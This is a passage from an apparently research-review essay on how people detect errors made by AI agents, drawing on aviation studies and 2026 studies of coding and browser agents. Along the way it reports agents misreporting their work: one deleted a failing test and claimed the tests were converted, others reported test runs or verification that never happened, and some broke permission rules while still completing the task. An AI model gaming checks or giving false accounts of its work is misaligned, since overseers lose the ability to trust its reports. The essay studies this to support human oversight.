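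Alexander foresaw that controllers might lose this advantage under plans to let pilots change their flight paths without permission. If controllers didn't know what a pilot intended, they couldn't judge whether an action was appropriate. Overseers already have this problem when an agent writes its own plan.

When one of the pilots found the error, Alexander could often also identify the cue that revealed it. Routine checks revealed 17 of 36 lapses and 12 of 37 mistakes. An overseer could likewise routinely compare the refunds with the original instruction. These checks can come late, however, and the crews usually had a violation to report by the time the checks revealed the lapses.

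The reports also suggest that people need outsiders more for some mistakes than for others. Pilots detected 12 of 24 errors that came from reasoning about an unfamiliar problem, but only 3 of 29 that came from applying a familiar rule where it didn't fit. Controllers found 17 of those 29. Alexander suggests that people working through a new problem feel unsure and look for evidence, while people applying a familiar rule are convinced they are right. If so, outsiders are most useful when someone has applied a plausible rule in the wrong place, as an agent does when it treats any two charges as double billing.

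In Barker's hospital study, the observer recorded errors that the nurses had missed. If fixation is the obstacle, the observer may have had an advantage from not having done the work, and overseers might likewise find agents' errors more easily than people find their own. But the study also judged each dose against the doctor's order, whereas the nurses worked from medication cards. Controllers, like the observer, had something to check against, because they knew what instruction they had given.

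Being an outsider seems to help people detect errors when they have an independent standard, but not much when they have to take their standard from whoever did the work. A manager who checks the refunds against the agent's own plan will approve every two-item refund, even if they are seeing the work for the first time.

### People who watch machines

When the other actor is a machine, errors are even harder to detect because people stop watching it closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, applies several ideas from automation research to agents. Automation complacency is paying less attention to a system because it usually works, and automation bias is accepting its suggestions even when they are wrong. People who become passive observers can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it means.

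Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse with use, because an overseer who no longer does the work loses the skill needed to judge it. They build on Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Adding a second person doesn't reliably solve this, since researchers have found automation bias in two-person crews as well as in people working alone.

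Evidence from flight decks is more mixed than this account suggests. Alexander found that one pilot detected the other's error in 26 of 121 reports from highly automated aircraft and in only 7 of 124 from conventional ones. Alexander had expected pilots on automated aircraft to miss more of each other's errors, because either pilot can give the automation an instruction without the other seeing it. Degani and others had found a similar difference in 1991 in reports of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. Crews on automated aircraft detected about 100 of 186 deviations, against about 70 of 185 on conventional aircraft.

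Alexander suggests that the extra displays of target altitude on automated aircraft may have helped. Crews may also have noticed errors later, so that more of them ended up in reports. The comparison concerns errors made by pilots, so it shows that people can still notice a colleague's error on an automated flight deck, but not how well they notice errors made by the automation itself.

Simulator studies come closer to that situation. In Nikolic and Sarter's *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, 12 airline pilots each flew a one-hour scenario with a pilot who was working with the researchers. The scenario included three challenging tasks and events involving the automation, which the researchers chose because they were likely to produce errors. The researchers compared each pilot's behaviour with an ideal sequence of steps and afterwards tested what the pilots knew about the systems.

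A related paper, *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), reports that pilots completed the scenario, but that the design of the feedback delayed detection and so made the disturbances more severe. Pilots rarely diagnosed what had gone wrong, because they lacked the knowledge or the time. A pilot can often manage without a diagnosis by steering the aircraft back to its path, but the shop's manager needs one because each kind of error requires a different repair.

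*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people treat an error differently when they believe an AI made it. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw a student's exercise, a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too generous in the other, where only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair grade.

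When a colleague's proposal was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average about 1.4 points from the fair grade. The AI label increased that distance by about 0.3 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers. When the proposal was too generous, the average distance was 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for the AI, which was not a statistically significant difference. So teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the proposal was too harsh.

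The list of correct answers made the fair grade easy to work out, so many of the teachers who left a harsh grade low may have seen the error but hesitated to overrule the grade. Goulas and colleagues interpret the effect as deference to the source. An overseer can fail in this way even after detecting an error. The experiment doesn't show how the label would affect people who had to find the error first.

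Goulas and colleagues think teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. This explanation is less certain than their main result, because they asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had graded, and because teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions. Younger, better-educated and more technically confident teachers appeared to defer most, which Monash Business School, in *AI blind spot*, calls one of the most striking findings. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious, because some of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

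### What to expect when people oversee agents

Overseers will probably catch an error in an agent's plan more easily than a wrong detail in its execution. To test this, researchers could give people who know the field a refund run with either the misreading of "billed twice" in the plan or a single wrong amount among the calls. The researchers would need to compare false-alarm rates as well as hit rates, and to allow for the plan being much shorter than the record of calls. Doireau's findings favour this prediction, but Alexander's don't support it. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. That habit would make wrong details even harder to catch, because someone who trusts the plan has less reason to read the calls.

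People who write down what they expect before they see a result will probably detect more errors. Otherwise they may adjust their expectations to the agent's answer, since people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The benefit probably depends on the error. An estimate of the total would help people notice 50 unnecessary refunds, but would hardly help them notice a single $360 slip.

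Experience should also help less after a change of model. Researchers could train people on the errors of one agent and then give them work from another that fails differently. If knowing the typical errors matters as much here as it does when people detect their own errors, they should catch a smaller share of errors after the switch, even though they have had just as much practice.

The teacher experiment suggests a narrower prediction about errors that look like caution. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses refunds to 30 customers in one run and wrongly pays refunds to 30 in another. Half the reviewers believe a colleague did the work, and the other half believe an agent did. Those who believe an agent did it should be more likely to accept the wrong refusals, but about equally likely to accept the wrong payments. In a real shop, the refused customers might reveal some of the errors that reviewers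 miss, because they have a reason to complain and the wrongly paid customers don't.

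## Do people find errors by following what the agent does?

An overseer can look for wrong actions by watching the agent live or by reading its trace afterwards. Doireau found that observers do better if they are present when the error happens, which is a reason to watch live, but people seldom do so in practice.

### Watching an agent live

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent as it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning during a run. When they did look, they skimmed to check that the actions roughly matched what the agent said it was doing. Three developers relied on indirect cues, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One had noticed that after half an hour to an hour, an agent starts doing things nobody asked for. Noticing a long run takes almost no attention, but it helps only with errors that come with long runs. In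 the refund example, it might prompt the manager to look for April refunds, but it would not help her notice a refund of $400 instead of $40, because the larger refund takes no longer.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers watched so little because they gave agents small tasks, so the agents finished quickly and the developers could check the results afterwards. Correcting an agent partway through also worked badly. One developer said that an agent doesn't recover even when given the right information, so the developer stops it, rewrites the instructions and starts again. Detecting an error early saves less work if the agent has to start again, but it still matters when the agent is sending out money.

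Data from a much larger group of users also suggest that people seldom step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. People who had used the agent for about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users.

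Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which newcomers approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users watch the agent live at least some of the time. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, since people interrupt more often when a task is complex.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than finding an error. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people already had the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Experienced users interrupted to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns, if these shares also hold for them.

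People object far more often after the agent has stopped than while it is working. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to log. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Baumann and colleagues conclude that people typically catch errors only when they inspect the output.

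This tenfold difference arose partly because people had little time to interrupt. Half of the turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, and 90% less than a minute and a half, so the agent had often finished before anyone could have read its log. Watching could matter more in the longest turns, but only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Not every objection points to an error, because some users were particular about how they wanted things done. The developers were early adopters who had volunteered to share their sessions, so other users may behave differently.

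*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, also found that in most cases where a misalignment between developer and agent was visibly resolved, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly, according to a summary by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Most misalignments took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no damage. Researchers can't tell from session logs how many errors the developers never noticed.

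Nadi (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) written by GitHub's Copilot agent. No person intervened in 58% of them. When developers did intervene, they typically went through only two rounds with the agent. Someone may have read some of the 58% carefully and found nothing wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent's work went unchecked.

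Watching agents live gets harder when one person runs several. *ParallelPilot* (Hosn, 2026) describes a planning tool and dashboard for developers who do this. In a test with 16 people, participants completed 63% more tickets on short coding tasks with the tool and supervised, on average, one more agent at peak. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

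Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to oversee agents in real time, because reviewing outputs misses some errors, but that they often can't keep up. An agent produces reasoning, tool calls and messages quickly and in several places, some of which change or disappear. The usage data fit this argument but don't establish it, because people who rarely interrupt an agent may have tried to follow it and failed, or may never have tried.

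### Four shortcuts in reviewing an agent's work

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews talked most about reviewing work after a run. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues might need to know exactly how the code worked. Others found it hard to be so thorough, because they had trouble understanding code they hadn't written and agents wrote a lot of it. After each fix, they also had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

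Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers took when reviewing an agent's work. Some checked the agent's plan instead of its work, treating the plan as proof of what it had done. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Many skimmed the output, the agent's stated reasons or a summary of the changes, expecting anything seriously wrong to stand out. Developers also tended to trust the agent when a task involved something they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked right.

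Another developer gave the same instructions to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. This check helps only to the extent that the agents make different errors. Two agents that both read "billed twice" as "charged twice in March" would produce the same wrong list of customers.

The interviews show that developers use these shortcuts, but not how many errors they miss as a result. A later study, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), gives some idea of the risk of the first shortcut. It compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log of actions, on average, agents never carried out 27.7% of the planned steps.

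That figure is only approximate. The researchers sorted steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so a planned edit counted as done if the agent edited any file. An agent that refunded the wrong customers would still count as having followed its plan. On the other hand, the model that extracted the plans sometimes added steps the agent hadn't stated. These made up 19% of the steps in a hand-checked sample, so some of the "abandoned" steps may never have been in a plan.

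Departing from the plan wasn't a sign of trouble either, since developers were about as likely to change an agent's code later whether or not the agent had followed its plan. So an overseer who compares the plan with the log will find many differences that don't matter.

An agent's final report can't replace its log. On average, a report referred to about one in eleven actions, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made only four claims. More seriously, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. An overseer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they agree even though the agent did something else. Some reports also claimed results that the agent hadn't checked. One stated that all tests had passed, although the log contained only searches through the test files and no test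 run.

### What people miss when they read a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) directly studied whether people find errors by reading traces. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

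In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family with two young children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the correct answer.

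The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other noticed only because they happened to be watching live at the right moment.

An overseer can read the relevant log entry and still miss an error because the entry is false, or can notice a problem and let it pass. While overseeing a pizza order, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website, but said "I'm just gonna trust it".

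Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants saw a finished task and its answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. One summary was a flowchart of the agent's main steps in order. Another explained the answer in a short text, with citations that linked to screenshots. The third listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. In the museum pass task, for example, the agent might assume that the family won't bring guests. The full trace was available with all three summaries.

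| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information to confirm" as a right response. Participants using the list of requirements and assumptions did best at judging both right and wrong answers, so they weren't catching more errors just by rejecting more answers. But the figures for wrong answers come from only about 23 judgements per summary, and the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements. The tasks also differed between summaries, so the errors may have been easier to see in the tasks with the list. People using the list spent longer on each task and opened the full trace more often, which may account for some of its advantage.

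The third study was a fairer comparison because the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new display, and half the answers were wrong. The new display put the requirements and assumptions next to the trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display.

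The detailed results imply that the new display didn't help people catch more errors. With each display, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers. The whole difference came from false alarms, with two for the ordinary trace and none for the new display. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. People who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace, so the new display seems to have made people surer of their wrong judgements.

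The hit rate may be lower than 54% in everyday use. Participants knew they were supposed to judge the answer, and many used the browser to do the task themselves, which may also have narrowed the gap between the displays. Several said they wouldn't normally make that much effort. However, they had only about five minutes per answer, which may have lowered the hit rate. All of them were familiar with agents, and the researchers wrote the summaries by hand, so the results may not hold for other users or for software-generated summaries.

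The models are a further limitation. The second study used runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the third used GPT-5, from 2025. A newer agent might guess fewer prices, but these studies can't show whether its remaining errors would be easier or harder for people to see.

A better display can help people find facts in a trace. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a test in which eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. They got 93% right with a new display and 80% with an existing one. But they knew what to look for, which people checking for errors usually don't. The contrast with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study suggests that making a trace easier to read solves only part of the problem, although both studies were very small.

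### Why a reasonable process persuades people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they could have followed a similar process. This is a sensible way to judge a plan, since people often know roughly how they would do a task, but it tells them much less about whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

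In the aquarium task, a sensible agent would open the aquarium's website, find the prices, and compare the cost of four visits with the cost of annual passes. A flowchart of these steps looks much the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. This may be why people caught the fewest wrong answers with the flowchart.

A process that looks reasonable is good evidence of a correct answer only if wrong answers usually come from processes that look unreasonable. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks reasonable in 90% of runs that end in a correct answer and 80% of runs that end in a wrong one. When an overseer sees a process that looks reasonable, the chance that the answer is correct rises only from 50% to 53%.

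People also checked the parts of the work where they could be certain. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants checked things such as the arithmetic, and some compared the screenshots with the text, while missing errors elsewhere. The arithmetic can be correct even when the agent has guessed a price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may have added to people's false confidence. The researchers had ticked every requirement that the trace recorded as met, even if it wasn't.

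These results partly fit the prediction that overseers judge plans better than details. Participants overlooked a price that the agent had guessed while following a sensible procedure. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a necessary step, checking whether the author of a review had a child. But none of the three studies compared errors in plans with errors in details, so they don't test the prediction.

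The assumption about residency counts against the prediction. Deciding which prices apply to a family is part of planning, yet ten of the 12 participants didn't notice the agent's decision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that agents make many such choices during a run, at points nobody could have predicted when reviewing the plan. The prediction probably holds only for decisions the agent states in its plan. In the refund run, reading the plan wouldn't reveal a choice the agent makes only when it reaches an ambiguous record.

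For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used a model to sort the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into planning and execution. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, and each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent. An overseer who reviews only the overall process will therefore see little of what the agent decided on its own.

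A list of assumptions is meant to reveal these hidden choices. Participants in the second study liked the list, and two of them used it to find errors. But it can help only with the assumptions it includes, and some participants in the third study worried that a short list had left something out.

### Errors that people can find only in the trace

People still need traces despite these problems. Participants in the second study liked the full Magentic-UI trace least overall, but ranked it first for checking an answer. Those who had the list of requirements and assumptions opened the trace eight times to understand what the agent had done, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. One participant explained that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to judge without knowing the order of the steps.

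Some errors leave no sign in the agent's report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one example, an agent had to update a set of tests. It couldn't get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and reported that it had converted the tests. The agent's recorded reasoning mentioned the deletion, but someone who read only the report would have had little reason to suspect it.

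An agent can also reach a correct result and make a false claim about how it checked it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify an essay. It gave the right title but said it had independently verified all the conditions in the question, which the trace didn't support. Anyone who only compared the title with the known answer would have approved the work. The false claim matters if the overseer relies on it when deciding how closely to check the agent's next answer.

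*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter agents' runs, provides the strongest evidence that traces contain useful clues. In 72% of the failed runs, something recorded before the failure contradicted the error. No agent acted on the contradiction in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs.

The same study shows why people need the trace to identify an error after detecting it. In 44 runs, a check by the agents wrongly approved faulty work. The original errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six errors that arose when one agent passed information to another, four misreadings of something the agent had observed, and two errors caused by faulty instructions. All 44 runs had the same visible failure, so an overseer would have to look in the trace to find which kind of error had caused it.

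The 72% figure comes from runs that the researchers already knew had failed, so it doesn't measure how many errors an overseer would detect by reading traces. An overseer also has to decide whether anything is wrong at all. Successful runs may contain apparent contradictions too, such as a failed search followed by a successful one, and a reader who treated each as an error would raise many false alarms.

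A trace may therefore be most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. Four participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study checked the agent's work only if something in the output looked unlikely or incorrect. This avoids a lot of reading, but it only catches errors that make the answer look strange. If the agent's guess at the aquarium's youth price is only a few dollars off, the final saving will look plausible, and someone who works this way won't open the trace.

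## Do people find errors by examining the result?

Agents often make errthat leave their answers looking normal. *Fail Loudly* (2026) counts silent errors in agents' data analysis, which are plausible but incorrect outputs with no explicit sign of failure. On 1,054 tasks, DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own work, produced 405 silent errors and failed to deliver an answer 84 times. RADAR, an agent built to reduce silent errors, produced 289 and failed to deliver an answer 24 times. RADAR had fewer failures of both kinds, but 92% of its failures were silent, compared with 83% for DS-STAR.

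People tend to start checking only once they see a problem. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) found that people with little experience of data visualisation rarely checked the charts they made with ChatGPT unless something looked wrong.

Experienced users seem to know that they miss some errors. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to each rate descriptions of five out of 23 kinds of agent failure. The failures they rated most severe were also those they rated hardest to notice. People who had encountered a failure rated it easier to notice than people who had not but thought it plausible. Experience may help people notice failures, but the difference may also arise because people can only report encountering failures they noticed.

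### An experiment with silent defects

A silent defect is an error that leaves the result plausible and lets the available tests pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find such defects. They gave each of 36 people a coding agent and six short Python programming tasks. In each task the agent wrote one function, such as one that calculates the total each member owes. Most participants rated their Python skill as intermediate.

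Participants had a written list of requirements. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They also had to run hidden checks, which the code had to pass before they could hand it in. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Each participant received correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code with a visible failure in two. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. This measure counts only defects that participants fixed, so it doesn't show how often they suspected correct code.

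The billing task shows why a defect can go undetected despite a good deal of checking. The function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored both refunds and cancelled charges. The table shows what three tests would return, using made-up amounts.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
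| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only the test with a refund reveals the defect. Someone could run the other two a hundred times, with different amounts, and get the right total every time.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to reconstruct how far each of the 71 cases got.

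| What participants did | Cases | Where others stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the required checks | 65 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 had the evidence but missed what it meant |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 4 recognised it but didn't fix it |

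Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code and editing it directly. That brings the total to 28.

Very few people accepted the pass without checking further. More people missed the error at the next step than at any other, when they made an extra check unrelated to what might be wrong. Some reran the example that came with the task, and others asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for, which is a weak test. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line. Once the agents had a complete solution, they tried to verify it more than 99% of the time, yet many errors remained. Even when a check correctly exposed an error, the agents fixed it only 49% of the time.

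In five cases, people also missed the error because they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one. For example, somebody who tests whether the billing function ignores cancelled charges has read the requirements and thought about what could go wrong, but the function handles cancellations correctly.

In another five cases, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't recognise it. In the billing task, for example, a participant might see a balance of $50 after a full refund and not realise that it should be zero. The agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also had trouble recognising contradictory evidence in their own traces. Finally, four participants recognised a defect but handed in code that still contained it, which is a failure of recovery rather than detection.

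Whether participants fixed a defect depended mostly on whether they produced the right evidence. They fixed 26 of 35 defects when they produced it and 2 of 36 when they didn't. The researchers could see only what people typed, ran or opened, so they may have missed some careful reading. Classifying messages also required judgement, and two coders agreed on 75% of the sample they both examined.

Some defects were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed nine of 12 defects in the billing task but only one of 12 in a task called Conflicts, where the function had to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on Conflicts and 6.1 on billing, so lack of time doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps most people already expect a refund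 to cancel a charge, but few already have a view on whether back-to-back classes overlap.

The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge this and say the large differences between tasks did not appear in their pilot.

### Confidence, time and skill

Participants were almost as confident when they had failed to fix a defect as when they had fixed it. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

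Asking how thoroughly someone checked may be slightly more useful if the manager can compare the answer with that person's usual answer. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. They rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task in which they fixed the defect. Comparing ratings between people didn't help, because people who generally called themselves thorough didn't spend more time or run more tests.

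Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code. When they found the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would find the defect.

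Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Frequent users had presumably seen more agent errors, but that wouldn't help them with questions specific to the task, such as whether back-to-back classes count as overlapping.

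Participants found 10 of 36 defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but in the second they were more likely to check something relevant and to understand what they saw. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had been sure of all three but failed one, concluded that the questions might contain traps and checked more carefully. Practice and differences between tasks may also have contributed to the improvement. Few reviewers outside a study learn so soon which errors they missed.

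Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 11 cases came from six people, and the two groups did partly different tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Overall, participants fixed about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

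Dissanayake and colleagues warn that short tasks, planted defects and a controlled agent don't capture the scale and uncertainty of real software development, or what current agents can do. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Developers may care more about their own projects than about an exercise, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But real projects rarely come with a complete, one-page list of requirements to check against.

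### Judging tests that a model wrote

Since people have trouble thinking of the right test, a developer might ask the agent to write tests and then review those instead of the code. This works only if people can tell a good test from a bad one. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, and here each condition described what a function's result should look like. The 86 programmers saw a short function, a description of its purpose and an assertion written by a model. They were told to assume the function was correct and judge the assertion.

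The programmers accepted 74% of correct assertions and rejected 49% of incorrect ones, so their verdicts were only weakly informative. If half of all assertions are wrong, a rejection raises the chance that an assertion is wrong from 50% to 65%, and an approval lowers it to 41%. The programmers' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

One function took two lists and returned the items they had in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeats. If the first list contained the number 1 twice and the second contained it once, the function would correctly return a single 1, but the assertion would require two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it. The function's description included two examples, but neither had a repeated item in the first list, so the assertion would have passed on both. The examples available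 for the billing code didn't reveal its error either.

The programmers weren't simply approving everything. For a function that matches parentheses, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one.

These results also help interpret the time difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Programmers who rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one took 97 seconds. The programmers didn't have to repair anything, so the extra time went into judging. On correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time.

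The researchers explained most of the assertions with comments in plain English, but even accurate comments produced no significant improvement. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than accurate ones. They also raised confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 without a comment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display of an agent's assumptions had a similar effect on people who missed an error.

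Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other developers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases in which developers thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an input on which it would fail, which is the most direct way to expose a bad assertion. In 14 of those 18, they did so to confirm a suspicion they already had.

Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience or knowledge of Python improved accuracy, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers fixed more defects. The results may differ because advanced programmers are better at inventing tests but no better at reading a dense line of logic. The difference could also be chance, because Dissanayake and colleagues studied few advanced programmers.

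GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model several generations old, wrote the assertions, and each concerned a single short function. Kaufman and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with more complex code, but they didn't test this. Newer models should write fewer bad assertions, so people would miss fewer errors, but this wouldn't make people any better at spotting the errors that remain.

### Right results from the wrong method

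In all these cases, someone with the right test could have seen that the result was wrong. Sometimes the result is right but the agent made an error in getting it. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, then asked an agent to compare how fast the flies moved in the two conditions. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent the whole group.

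The agent's figures were close enough to the true averages that the researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had done the analysis. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies move at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres per second. An agent that uses only the third fly will get the correct average, 14. If it again uses only one fly from another group, and that fly is the fastest, its answer may be badly wrong. In real research, nobody knows the true average to compare it with.

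*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a related problem, in which an agent reaches the correct final state but breaks a mandatory rule on the way. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, the agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). They lacked a necessary permission in 164 runs and did or said something without evidence for it in 126, and some runs had both faults.

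Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, at 82%, but it broke a rule in 36% of the runs it completed, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Violations were also more common in harder cases, affecting 45% of completed runs, compared with 11% in the easiest. People who check only outcomes would therefore be misled most often about the hardest cases, which are probably the ones they most want to delegate.

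### What a scientist can expect to see

Ryo's plot of a walking fly's front legs, by contrast, can reveal an error at a glance. The plot comes from a task in which an agent had to label each frame of a video by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Before looking at the labels, Ryo checks that the lines for the left and right legs move in opposite directions.

This check works because Ryo's expectation comes from how flies walk, not from anything the agent produced. The expectation is also specific, since it requires two lines to move in opposition. Almost any plot would pass if it only had to "look reasonable."

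The agent then calculates each leg's speed and smooths out the noise. It labels a leg as planted below 20 millimetres per second and as swinging above that. Ryo accepts that other methods could be just as valid, but can draw this cut-off on the graph and see whether the labels follow it.

If the agent had shifted every label by one frame because two programming languages number lists differently, neither plot would reveal it. As long as a leg stays planted or in the air for several frames at a time, most of the labels would still be correct, and only those for the frames where it lands or lifts off would be wrong. The share of time each leg spends on the ground would hardly change. To find the shift, somebody would have to check the label of a frame in which a foot touches down against the video.

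### When a result is informative

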